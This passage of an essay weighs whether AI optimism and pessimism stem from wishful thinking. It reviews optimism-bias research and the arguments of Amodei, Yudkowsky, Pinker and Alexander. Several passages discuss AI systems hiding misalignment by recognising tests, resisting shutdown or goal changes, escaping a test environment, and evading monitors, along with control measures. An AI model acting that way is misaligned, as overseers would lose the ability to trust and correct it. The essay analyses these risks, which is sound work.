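The people who set the goals did not cause all of this overpricing. It was absent when the markets opened and appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person who set the goal never bet. In markets about outside events, other traders lowered the price by 4.5 points on the first day, towards the rate at which such events usually happen. In markets about someone's goal, they lowered it by only 0.8 points. Yet they were willing to bet against events the person would not want, such as falling ill, and those prices were close to right.

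This tilt towards yes looks like sympathy, since traders apparently sided with whoever had set the goal. Chen and colleagues think lack of information could also explain it. A stranger who reads "Will I finish my thesis by Friday?" knows the plan but not the history of missed deadlines, and may treat the plan as evidence. Traders who had dealt with the person before did no better or worse than strangers, which fits lack of information somewhat better than sympathy. The markets were inaccurate mostly because traders failed to tell which people would succeed, and less because of the general tilt towards yes.

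When an AI company announces that it will solve alignment before building superintelligence, the public is in a similar position to the stranger reading about the thesis. A reader can overestimate the company's chances without wishing it well, because she knows its plan and has no comparable cases to judge it by. Telling her about such cases would do more to correct her than accusing her of wishful thinking.

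### An optimism that may be a statistical illusion

Many psychologists believe that people in general are optimistic, based largely on results from a method Neil Weinstein introduced around 1980. A researcher asks people how likely they are to experience something, such as heart disease, compared with the average person of their age and sex. They answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Since everyone's risks must average out to the average risk, the mean answer ought to be zero. For misfortunes, it is usually below zero, as though people thought bad things happened mostly to others.

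Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that the method would produce this result even if nobody were biased. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 will get a certain disease, and that all 1,000 know their own future. The 950 who will stay healthy have a risk of zero, which is a little below the average of 5%, so they answer −1. The 50 who will fall ill answer +3, the highest number available. The mean is:

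(950 × −1 + 50 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = −0.8

A researcher would report that the group was optimistic, although every member gave a correct answer. The mean would be zero only if the 50 unlucky people each answered +19, and the scale does not go that high.

Real people don't know their futures, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree if they know something about their own risk. A non-smoker is right to think she is less likely than average to get lung cancer. Small samples make the problem worse, because they often contain too few of the unlucky people. A random group of 25 has a 28% chance of including none of the 5% of people who get the disease.

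The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for good fortune. If 50 people in 1,000 will become rich, the other 950 will again answer −1 and the mean will again be −0.8, but the group will now look pessimistic. If answers reflect wishes, people should rate their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. If answers reflect the arithmetic, people should rate their chances below average for all rare events, good or bad.

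Harris and colleagues tested this on 102 female students at Cardiff University, using 40 possible life events and a scale from −5 to +5. They also asked how many students out of 100 would experience each event. These are some of the answers:

| Event | Students out of 100 expected to experience it | Mean answer, compared with the average student |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted** | | |
| Own a home | 72 | +1.28 |
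| Starting salary above £20,000 | 53 | +0.40 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | 13 | −1.38 |
| Marry a millionaire | 4 | −1.52 |
| **Unwanted** | | |
| Break a bone | 48 | +0.38 |
| Injury in a road accident | 27 | +0.41 |
| Lung cancer | 13 | −1.21 |
| AIDS | 3 | −1.75 |

The students thought they were unlikely to get lung cancer, but also unlikely to earn a high salary. On average, they rated themselves less likely than the average student to experience misfortunes (−0.32) and even less likely to experience good events (−0.46). The perceived frequency of an event explained 58% of the variation between events, while its desirability explained none on its own.

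Harris and colleagues then ran four experiments that avoided this problem by giving participants the information they needed to estimate a chance. In one, people imagined making four draws from a bag of six counters, putting the counter back each time. Some of them stood to lose a real £5 if they drew the red one. If wishes lowered estimates, people should have rated their own chance of losing money lower than a stranger's. They did not do so in any of the four experiments. The defect in Weinstein's method does not affect the football study, though, because Massey and colleagues could compare the fans' predictions with the bookmakers' forecasts and the results of the games.

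### The dispute over good news and bad news

Tali Sharot and her colleagues studied how people change their minds. Each participant estimates her chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or a serious illness. After each estimate she sees how common the misfortune is among people like her, and later she estimates her own chance again. The figure she sees is good news if it is lower than her first estimate and bad news if it is higher. Sharot and colleagues found that people moved their estimates further towards the figure after good news than after bad news. This could explain how people stay optimistic even after they learn the facts.

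In 2016 Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues argued that this finding was another illusion. The main account of the argument here comes from their opponents, Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, who summarise three objections before answering them:

- Researchers may mistake good news for bad. A woman who lives on a quiet street might put her own chance of being robbed at 10% and other people's at 40%. If she learns that the general figure is 30%, the task counts this as bad news because 30 is more than 10. To her it is good news, since robbery is rarer than she thought. Garrett and Sharot reply that two earlier studies had asked people for both estimates, and the bias remained when researchers sorted the news correctly.
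- A perfectly rational person could show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues simulated such people and got an apparent optimistic bias. Garrett and Sharot reply that the simulation depended on nearly all of them having reason to think they were at lower risk than average. In one of their own studies, they worked out a likelihood ratio for what participants seemed to know about their own risk, where a figure below 1 points to a lower risk than other people's. The mean was 1.12, which was not significantly different from 1, and rational people with ratios close to 1 would show no bias. They acknowledge, however, that the same participants gave lower average estimates for their own risks than for other people's.
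- The pattern reversed for good events. Shah and colleagues found that people responded more to bad news about pleasant events, which is the opposite of what wishes would produce. Garrett and Sharot reply that some of these events were almost certain to happen, such as attending a friend's birthday party at some point in one's life. Someone who already says 99% has no room to respond to good news.

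Garrett and Sharot's most important argument is that the scale leaves more room to overestimate an uncommon event than to underestimate it. If an event happens to 20% of people and participants can enter any number from 0 to 100, they can overestimate it by as much as 80 points but underestimate it by only 20. People who revise their estimates downwards will therefore tend to make bigger changes. A downward revision is good news about a disease but bad news about a promotion, so the group looks optimistic about the disease and pessimistic about the promotion. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who guessed at random and had no wishes, and the simulation produced the same reversal that Shah and colleagues had found. In a new study of events whose rates centred on the middle of the scale, Garrett and Sharot found that people responded more to good news than to bad, for both pleasant and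 unpleasant events.

In 2022, Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn returned to the question using events that people neither want nor fear, so that a wish could not be the cause if participants still revised their estimates more in one direction. They reported that participants did revise more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought.

In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalysed the data and found that only one of four methods gave a statistically significant effect when they combined all four experiments. Their conclusion that there was no bias goes a little too far, because the other three methods gave p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also objected that most of the events were uncommon, which favours large downward revisions for the reason they had given six years earlier.

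Garrett and Sharot then ran their own version with 100 people and everyday events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Their main analysis found no difference between upward and downward revisions. But when they applied Burton and colleagues' other methods, two showed larger upward revisions and one showed larger downward revisions. The same answers supported all three conclusions, so the choice of method must matter a great deal, and this should lower one's confidence in both camps. They had not preregistered the study, which means they had not committed to a method of analysis in advance.

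People outside Sharot's research group have also run the original task. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022), Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues gave it to healthy people and to people with symptoms of fairly severe depression. Only the healthy participants responded more to good news than to bad news about misfortunes. In half of the questions, participants estimated the chance that a misfortune would *not* happen to them, so that good news meant a higher number and any general tendency to revise downwards should have largely cancelled out. The results for pleasant events were inconclusive.

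The case for one-sided updating is thus reasonably good for personal misfortunes and weak for pleasant events. It gives us a reason to watch how AI optimists respond to bad news and how pessimists respond to good news, but behaviour in a laboratory task about burglary cannot establish how either group responds to news about alignment.

### Fear as a source of error

Depressed people may update more evenly, but that doesn't show that gloomy people see the world as it is, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. *Depressive realism*, a review that combines the results of many studies, gives little support to this idea. Studies without an objective standard of accuracy found a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations, while those with one found almost none (0.03). A pessimist about AI therefore cannot claim to be more accurate just because she is less cheerful.

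People sometimes overestimate the chance of an event because it would be terrible. In one experiment, Harris and colleagues asked 389 Americans to imagine a container falling from the air onto an area crossed by underground streams that supplied a city's drinking water. Some read that the container held a poison that would kill thousands of people if it reached a stream. Others read that its contents would only make the water taste slightly different. Everyone saw the same map, so the chance of hitting a stream was the same. In this scenario and a similar one with dice, people gave higher estimates when the outcome was bad.

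This is closer to the fear of an AI catastrophe than most laboratory work, because everyone in the city would share the disaster. Whether the city was the participants' own made no significant difference. The experiment shows that a frightening outcome can seem more probable than the evidence warrants. It does not show why the danger raised the estimates, and people who imagine a poisoned reservoir for a few minutes may judge danger differently from someone who has studied AI for years.

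However, an inflated estimate can be more accurate. In the first experiment with the bag of counters, the true chance of drawing the red counter at least once in four draws was 52% (1 − (5/6)⁴). People estimated it at 37% when nothing was at stake and at 46% when a player stood to lose £5, so the possible loss happened to bring their estimates closer to the truth. The effect disappeared when Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better procedure, so it may not be reliable. Still, it illustrates how hard it is to tell whether fear has distorted a forecast without knowing the right answer.

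### From personal risks to a shared one

Most of this research concerns events that happen to some people and not others, at rates that researchers can look up. A woman can believe that she is less likely than her neighbours to get cancer, but she can hardly believe that she is less likely than they are to die in human extinction. We therefore can't use comparative optimism, if it exists, to infer how people think about extinction. It could still affect what they expect from AI at work, where many people might think that AI will replace other people's jobs but not their own.

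The updating task can't be applied directly to optimism about AI either, because it depends on telling participants the true rate. Nobody can tell an optimist what percentage of civilisations survive the invention of superintelligence. Without that figure, an observer can't work out how much the optimist should have changed her estimate, and so can't easily show that she changed it too little.

Kunda's account of how people justify their beliefs probably applies better to AI, since it does not depend on known rates. If people believe what they want only when they can make a plausible case for it, this should be easiest when there are respectable arguments on both sides and no experiment can settle the matter soon. Superintelligence fits that description unusually well. An intelligent person can find serious researchers who agree with her, whether she wants to be hopeful or to despair.

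People also have some control over how AI turns out, and this can make a wish a good reason to expect success. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out of their review for this reason. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and she is right to take this into account when she estimates her chances. Similarly, the head of an alignment team may reasonably expect her own determination to improve the odds a little. Someone who only reads about AI in the newspaper cannot use her own wishes this way. She could argue that nearly everyone wants to survive and that this will make people careful, but then she needs evidence that companies and governments act on that wish.

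The football fans were about 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite, and traders on Manifold overestimated people's success at their own goals by about 4 points. Neither figure translates directly into a probability of survival, and wishes may have a larger effect when the stakes are higher. But the p(doom) figures attributed to Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky are about 95 points apart. Explaining that gap would take a far larger bias than the one found in either study, so most of it probably comes from the reasons each man finds convincing.

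## Weighing the reasons for expecting a good outcome

To find out whether LeCun or Yudkowsky is closer to the truth, a listener has to compare their reasons, and should do so before asking what either man would like to be true. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he came to be wrong.

People on both sides of the AI dispute often explain away their opponents' beliefs instead of answering their arguments. On The Deep Dish, a writer who once feared AI doom but is now a sceptic admits to being embarrassed by other sceptics, who mostly say that the worriers have read too much science fiction or have reinvented religion. Prospect argues that the real answer to predictions of extinction concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities, and accuses the technology industry of cultivating a myth of super-smart men. Among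 the pessimists, Berlinski gives a reason for worry in *Why Can't We Just Tell it to Behave?*, that nobody knows how to control AI, but she also suspects that her opponent refuses to grasp her point because he feels threatened.

Answering a charge about motives takes effort and settles very little. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to people who think AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices. One of his points is that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried. If he is right on every point, he has shown that the people giving these warnings are sincere, but they could still be mistaken about superintelligence.

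### Machines that learned from people

One of Amodei's reasons for hope in *The Adolescence of Technology* is the way companies train AI models. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and in the process it acquires humanlike dispositions. The older theory of rogue AI was about a machine that relentlessly pursues a single fixed goal, so that more power is always useful to it. Amodei says that real models do not behave this way, and if he is right, some of the most frightening arguments apply to a kind of machine that nobody has built.

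A humanlike AI could still be harmful, because people lie, bear grudges and seize power, and they have written about all of it at length. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions the further worry that models may learn from science fiction how an AI is supposed to behave, and may take inspiration from its plots about taking over the world. Amodei's argument therefore also depends on later training bringing out the decent dispositions and suppressing the others. Existing models mostly behave well, although in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. People disagree about how much the good behaviour proves.

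Yudkowsky answers that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Engineers train and test a model while it is too weak to overpower anyone, but they have to rely on it once it is strong enough to do so. No test has therefore covered the situation in which its good behaviour matters most. A model that behaves well while it is weak may be safe, or it may behave well only because misbehaving would not yet succeed.

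The problem gets worse if a model can tell when it is in a test. Suppose a safe model would pass a set of safety tests 95% of the time, and a tester starts with a credence of 50% that her model is safe. The figures are invented:

- An unsafe model that cannot recognise tests would pass 20% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and her credence should rise to 83%.
- An unsafe model that usually recognises tests, and behaves itself during them, would pass 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.06, and her credence should rise only to 51%.

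She sees the same clean result in both cases. In an extreme version of this story, years of good behaviour would be almost worthless as evidence. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes such a version from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped to write. A superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

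Optimists understandably find such stories exasperating, since no good news seems to count against them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. But a theory of hidden misalignment does have consequences that people can look for. Models presumably became good at recognising tests gradually. If training tended to produce power-seekers, the earlier and less perceptive models should have failed tests much more often than safe models would, so their passes still count as evidence at something like the higher ratio. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest when it rests on those earlier models. It gets weaker with each generation that is better at recognising tests, unless researchers can also find evidence inside the model that does not depend on its behaviour.

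Some optimism does not depend on AI being humanlike. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that AI systems will have alien motivations and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". Similarly, a guide dog may work for food and not know why its owner is going to the bank, but it can still take him safely across the roads it has learned to cross. Its motives don't have to be good in every situation a dog could face.

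The first critical try is the first time an AI has a real chance to seize control, which is one of the situations that matter. Carlsmith proposes controlling what an AI can do as well as what it wants, so that it does not get an easy opportunity to seize control while its motives are still in doubt. This looks feasible for a system that works under supervision on limited tasks. It gets harder as systems become more capable and their owners want to give them more authority, so these restrictions mainly delay the problem.

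### Using AI to align AI

Carlsmith would use that time to put fairly safe AI systems to work, above all on how to make the next generation safe. The number of human researchers would then no longer limit progress on alignment. Some people in the field are encouraged by how alignment work is going. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the problem looks solvable. His colleague Hubinger had written in late 2025 that it remained unsolved. Both can be true, and the harder question is whether people will solve it before they build something they must get right.

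Suppose that ten generations of AI each help to align the next. With invented figures, the result depends almost entirely on how the risk changes from one handover to the next:

- If every handover has a 5% risk of going wrong, the chance that all ten go well is 60% (0.95¹⁰).
- If the first has a 5% risk and each generation's help halves the risk of the next handover, the chance is 90%.
- If the first has a 5% risk and the risk rises by a quarter each time, because each new model is harder to check, the chance is 15%.

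An optimist who relies on automated research is betting that AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of alignment. This would be a good bet in many fields, where results can be measured. Someone who asks an AI to make a program run faster, for example, can time the program before and after. She has no comparable test for whether the AI's successor would betray its users given the chance, so she must partly trust the AI's judgement. AI may therefore speed up the parts of alignment research that people can score and do much less for the rest. A lab could report impressive progress whether or not the help was keeping up with the difficulty.

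All this would be easier if researchers could see what a model is thinking. According to a July 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, they can, because anyone can now click to read a chatbot's deliberations. This is useful when the written reasoning reflects what actually produces the answer, but much less so if the model can reach its decision without writing it down, or can write something different. Models may also be getting harder to monitor, as OpenAI reported of its newest model in September 2026.

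A model that is hard to monitor may still behave well, so this is not direct evidence of misalignment. It does make the third invented case more likely relative to the second. Someone who was optimistic because researchers could read the models' reasoning should have become somewhat less optimistic.

### One scale of intelligence

Other optimists think the idea of superintelligence rests on a confusion. The best known is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Alexander challenged to a public debate in September 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments there instead. He calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

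Pinker objects that pessimists treat intelligence as a scale of power that runs from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an AI that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He adds that such a system is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that his argument requires only the ordinary sense of intelligence. In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, the process that produced the improvement is still going, and at some point the result will exceed human intelligence. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets, often without special training in either. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the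 variation in models' test scores. Psychologists have found a similar general factor in humans and rats.

He also cites a joke paper from 2017 which argued that machines could never be larger than people, because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, so size is not a single quantity. But a cruise ship is larger than a person by any reasonable measure. A comparison can be too vague to rank two similar things and still be clear when the things are very different.

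Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. He accepts that AI is currently uneven, better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but if all its abilities keep improving, even the weakest will eventually surpass ours. We can't infer from the correlation between abilities when that will happen, or whether progress will stop first. Test scores may also overstate the models' abilities. The Persuasion essay remarks that a system can pass the bar exam, which mostly requires recalling the law, without being competent to practise it.

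Pinker's point about observation is stronger. Even a superintelligence couldn't work out by thought alone which of a thousand compounds cures a disease. It would have to wait for trials. This counts against stories in which an AI invents a decisive weapon over a weekend, and the extra time might let people notice that something was wrong. But waiting for trials would also delay cures, so an optimist who relies on this argument should expect the benefits of AI to arrive later. And a hostile AI could develop much of what it would need, such as skill at breaking into computers, by practising on computers.

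### Competence without ambition

Pinker next objects that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, as IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports. Humans are intelligent and often domineering because of how we evolved, but engineers could build one trait without the other. His main target is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that, when told to make paperclips, sacrifices humanity to make more of them.

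Pessimists mostly agree that a machine need not be malicious or ambitious. Singal notes that they have long said so, and that their favourite illustration is the paperclip maximiser. They claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on, to keep people from changing the goal, to gather resources and to improve itself, which they call instrumental convergence. Clark explains in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that this requires no desire for domination, only "competence aimed at a goal". He gives an example from his conversations with ChatGPT, which kept ending its answers with teasers that drew him into another question. When he asked what it wanted, it told him that "want" was a figure of speech. A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence about how it works, but the teasers did keep him talking.

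The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses pessimists of inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of definition, but the essay argues that much of their case makes sense only if a machine really wants things. It also argues that whether a machine really wants things affects our predictions about it.

The chess engine Stockfish supports each side to some extent. It protects its king and gathers material because doing so helps it win, and its lack of desires doesn't keep an opponent from losing. But it never tries to stop anyone from closing the laptop when it is winning, because it considers only chess moves and can't use anything outside the board to help it win. Instrumental convergence requires a system that can represent the wider world, act in it and pursue an aim consistently over a long period.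 A system may be able to do all of this without being conscious.

Pinker is right that intelligence alone does not produce a struggle for power, but companies are selling agents that plan, use computers and work on a task for hours. We still need to know whether training gives such agents stable aims that conflict with ours, or a jumble of habits that mostly lead them to follow instructions. Amodei's evidence is relevant to that question, unlike remarks about malice.

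### Learning from accidents

Pinker takes several dangers of AI seriously, including biological terrorism, cyberattacks and agents that act without proper restraint. He thinks the remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He doesn't think talk of doom helps. The record of other technologies is encouraging. The Persuasion essay lists railways, cars, aviation and nuclear energy among inventions that societies learned to regulate, usually through government standards.

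Engineers made many of these technologies safe by studying what went wrong. When an air crash kills the people on board, investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the next aircraft. Yudkowsky says this kind of learning will not be available. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the opposing arguments of two Lex Fridman podcast guests, premise by premise. LeCun says that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, in a continuing contest that no single event ends. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that an existential risk allows no second chance.

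LeCun's history is accurate, but it includes only dangers that people survived, so we cannot infer from it how well countermeasures would work against one that left no survivors. It does support expecting people to respond well to smaller failures, if AI becomes dangerous gradually enough for such failures to occur.

Yampolskiy's argument against permanent control of superintelligence shows only that the risk of failure is above zero. He compares such control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need enormously complex software to remain free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody could guarantee that, but people live below dams that nobody can guarantee will stand forever. If the yearly risk stays at 1%, the total reaches 63% after a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but if it stays at 0.01%, the total is 1%. To make his case, he would have to show that the yearly risk is high and will stay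 high.

Pinker concedes, according to IT之家, that he did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. If careful engineering makes technology safe, and the companies are being reckless, then his argument supports only the conditional claim that AI will go well if people become more careful. To turn this into a forecast, he would need to say how likely that is, but he seems disinclined to put numbers on such things. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange, quotes him as dismissing Alexander's 25–30% chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points". The gibe has some force, but Pinker's own view that the danger is exaggerated is also an estimate, and omitting the number doesn't make it a better one.

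### Other dangers that AI could reduce

AI might also protect humanity from dangers unrelated to AI. The Persuasion essay suggests that the systems people fear could develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one, and could help with asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that biological and nuclear war are real existential risks, while extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" on a par with an alien invasion.

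The argument is valid, because a person who cares about survival should care about the total risk and not only AI's share of it. But it favours AI only if AI removes more risk than it adds. Suppose the other dangers add up to a 6% chance of catastrophe this century and advanced AI would halve it, removing 3 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI adds 1 point of its own should conclude that building it makes humanity safer, while someone who thinks it adds 10 should conclude that building it makes humanity much less safe, even if they agree about the vaccines. Kaplan's conclusion depends on his low estimate of the danger from AI, so he cannot use the vaccines to support that estimate.

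Delay also does less harm than the argument implies. If those 6 points are spread evenly over the century, a ten-year pause exposes humanity to about 0.6 points of risk from other sources, and AI would have removed only half of that. A pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by more than 0.3 points. People would also die during those years of diseases that AI might have cured, which is a serious harm, though different in kind from extinction.

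The same abilities can create some of the dangers they are meant to reduce. The essay says that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but that the risk is "just as real without it". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI would transform vaccine research. If AI makes expert biologists so much more productive, it probably helps malicious ones too. Defenders could still prevail, since far more people work on vaccines than on creating plagues, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a virus can spread while a new vaccine is still being tested and manufactured. Asteroids are a better example for the optimist because hardly anyone is trying to cause an impact.

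### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Nearly all of these arguments depend on forecasts about AI and claims about causes. Koçak and colleagues found much the same pattern in public debate. They collected what guests said about the risks and effects of AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each broke the guests' arguments into premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the results with the source and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

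On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person, and the models judged that 82% of these pairs contradicted each other. The models then looked for the premises at which the two arguments came apart, and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, each kind's share of the roots would match its share of the premises. It did not, either for existential risk or for the effect of AI on jobs:

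| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The two sides spend much of their time discussing present facts but disagree about them comparatively little. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how gradually its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures. Across the podcast, the most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans (12 speakers), and the most common optimistic one was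 that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near future (10 speakers). Values and definitions seemed to matter more in a third debate, about AI companions, but there were too few arguments to be sure.

The guests of one podcast that leans towards science and technology are not a fair sample of opinion. Language models also made the crucial judgements about who disagreed with whom. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the comparison of opponents. Reassuringly, an earlier project in which opposing experts argued for months also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes instead of morals, but those experts hardly converged.

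Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led them to their view, so the results are not evidence against wishful thinking. If anything, they show where to look for it, because wishes can influence guesses more easily than beliefs about facts that anyone can check. When an optimist and a pessimist agree about everything except how AI will develop, each should ask whether she would have made the same guess if it had led to the other conclusion.

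### Swapping the conclusion

She can ask that question about a whole argument by keeping its form and changing its conclusion. If she would reject the new version, she needs a further reason to accept the original.

The Persuasion essay claims that the apocalyptic argument is easy to dismiss because it sounds much more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity." But this only compares how easy the two conclusions are to believe, and wishing for an outcome affects how believable it seems. A fair test would check whether the essay's own objections also apply to the hopeful conclusion.

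Several of the essay's arguments against pessimism about AI also weaken the case for optimism. The essay attributes belief in an AI apocalypse to science fiction, but science fiction is also full of wise machines that look after us. It says that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that comparing machines with people is a fool's errand. If so, nobody can say that AI will be better than human scientists at designing a universal vaccine. An optimist could rightly reply that AI only has to be good at that particular job, but a pessimist can say the same about hacking. The essay also argues that self-improvement cannot run away because nearly all processes reach a point where they stop improving. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether AI would stop before it could save us or after it could destroy us. Finally, the essay warns that hampering AI "might" block the tools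 we need to survive, yet it gives little weight to what AI might do when pessimists cite this as a reason for drastic measures.

One difference that remains after the swap is that thousands of people are trying to make AI useful and almost nobody is trying to make it exterminate us. Outcomes that people work towards are more likely than ones they work to avoid, so this is a respectable reason for optimism. But it depends on AI systems doing roughly what their makers intend, which brings back the question of alignment that the essay was meant to avoid.

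Pessimistic arguments can fail too. Yampolskiy says that complex software always has bugs, so nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay under control. One could equally say that complex plans always go wrong, so nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will manage to take over. Both are true, but we can't infer from either what will probably happen. The argument about the first critical try also applies to a misaligned AI, which may not get a second attempt if it tries to seize power and fails, because people will have seen what it was doing. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the AI can wait until it is confident, whereas companies in a race cannot. This reply strengthens the argument because it gives a reason why the two cases differ.

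### Asking the other side

Someone may pass this test and still argue against a position that nobody holds. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", which a person passes by stating the opposing view so well that its supporters cannot tell her from one of their own. A simpler version is to write down an opponent's argument and ask him whether the description is accurate.

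Neither Pinker nor Alexander does well by this standard. Pinker describes a scale of intelligence that ends in "perfect omniscience", and Alexander replies that his argument needs only a machine cleverer than people. Alexander suggests that Pinker thought it implausible, at each stage, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was, but one of the remarks he quotes in support, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", is a much weaker claim. Each has therefore refuted something the other could disown. Their more interesting disagreement is over how far a very intelligent system would still have to rely on slow experiments, and it gets less attention than it deserves.

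A better example comes from a dispute among people who are all worried about AI. Alexander argued against urging companies and countries to stop building superintelligence whatever their rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagreed strongly, but he first listed the steps of Alexander's case and labelled the list as his attempt at this test. According to the list, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that without one, stopping unilaterally would reduce the chances of survival. Readers can tell the summary from the criticism, and Alexander can correct the summary without having to answer the criticism.

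People cannot judge for themselves whether they have passed an ideological Turing test, which requires stating an opponent's view in a way the opponent would accept. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Liron Shapira titles one part of a recorded debate "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", but that was for his opponent, Steven Balik, to decide. Balik could have agreed that Shapira passed without changing his own mind, and he went on to defend calling Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist".

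Describing a view accurately is hard because people leave so much out. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their collection depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. When they compared kinds of premise, the unstated ones were most often values or definitions. Anyone restating the argument has to supply the missing premise, and will be tempted to supply a foolish one. Barnett and colleagues raise another difficulty, that no single text makes the case for doom on behalf of everyone who believes it. An optimist can deal with this by answering a particular person's argument. If she chooses Yudkowsky, she will need to explain how people could learn from failures before one of them is fatal. A pessimist who chooses Amodei will need to explain why training on human writing, followed by years of mostly good behaviour, should count for so little.

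## Allowing for interests and group loyalty

A listener who cannot judge whether a company's tests would catch a model hiding its intentions has to rely on someone else's answer, and the people who know most about the tests usually work for the company. How much weight their answer deserves depends on how likely they would be to give the same answer if it were false.

The figures here are invented. Suppose the head of an AI company would call humanity's odds good 95% of the time when they are good and 85% of the time when they are not, because investors and staff expect to hear it. A listener with a credence of 50% who hears him say so should rise only to 53% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85)). Now suppose an insider would issue a warning that costs her dearly 30% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it is not. If she does, a listener who gave the danger 50% should move to 86%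 (0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05)). The same assumptions determine what to think if the company head doesn't call the odds good, or if the insider keeps quiet:

| What the listener observes | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The company head calls the odds good | 95 ÷ 85 = 1.1 | 53% that they are good |
| The company head declines to call them good | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 | 75% that they are not good |
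| The insider issues a costly warning | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 86% that the danger is real |
| The insider stays silent | 95 ÷ 70 = 1.4 | 58% that the danger is not real |

The company head has an interest in sounding optimistic, so his optimism is almost useless as evidence, but any pessimism from him is well worth hearing. The insider's silence is only mildly reassuring, because most insiders in the example keep quiet even when the danger is real.

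The 86% depends on the insider being able to tell real danger from imagined danger. Her willingness to suffer for the warning shows that she means it, but people have given up careers and fortunes for false beliefs.

### What rewards optimism

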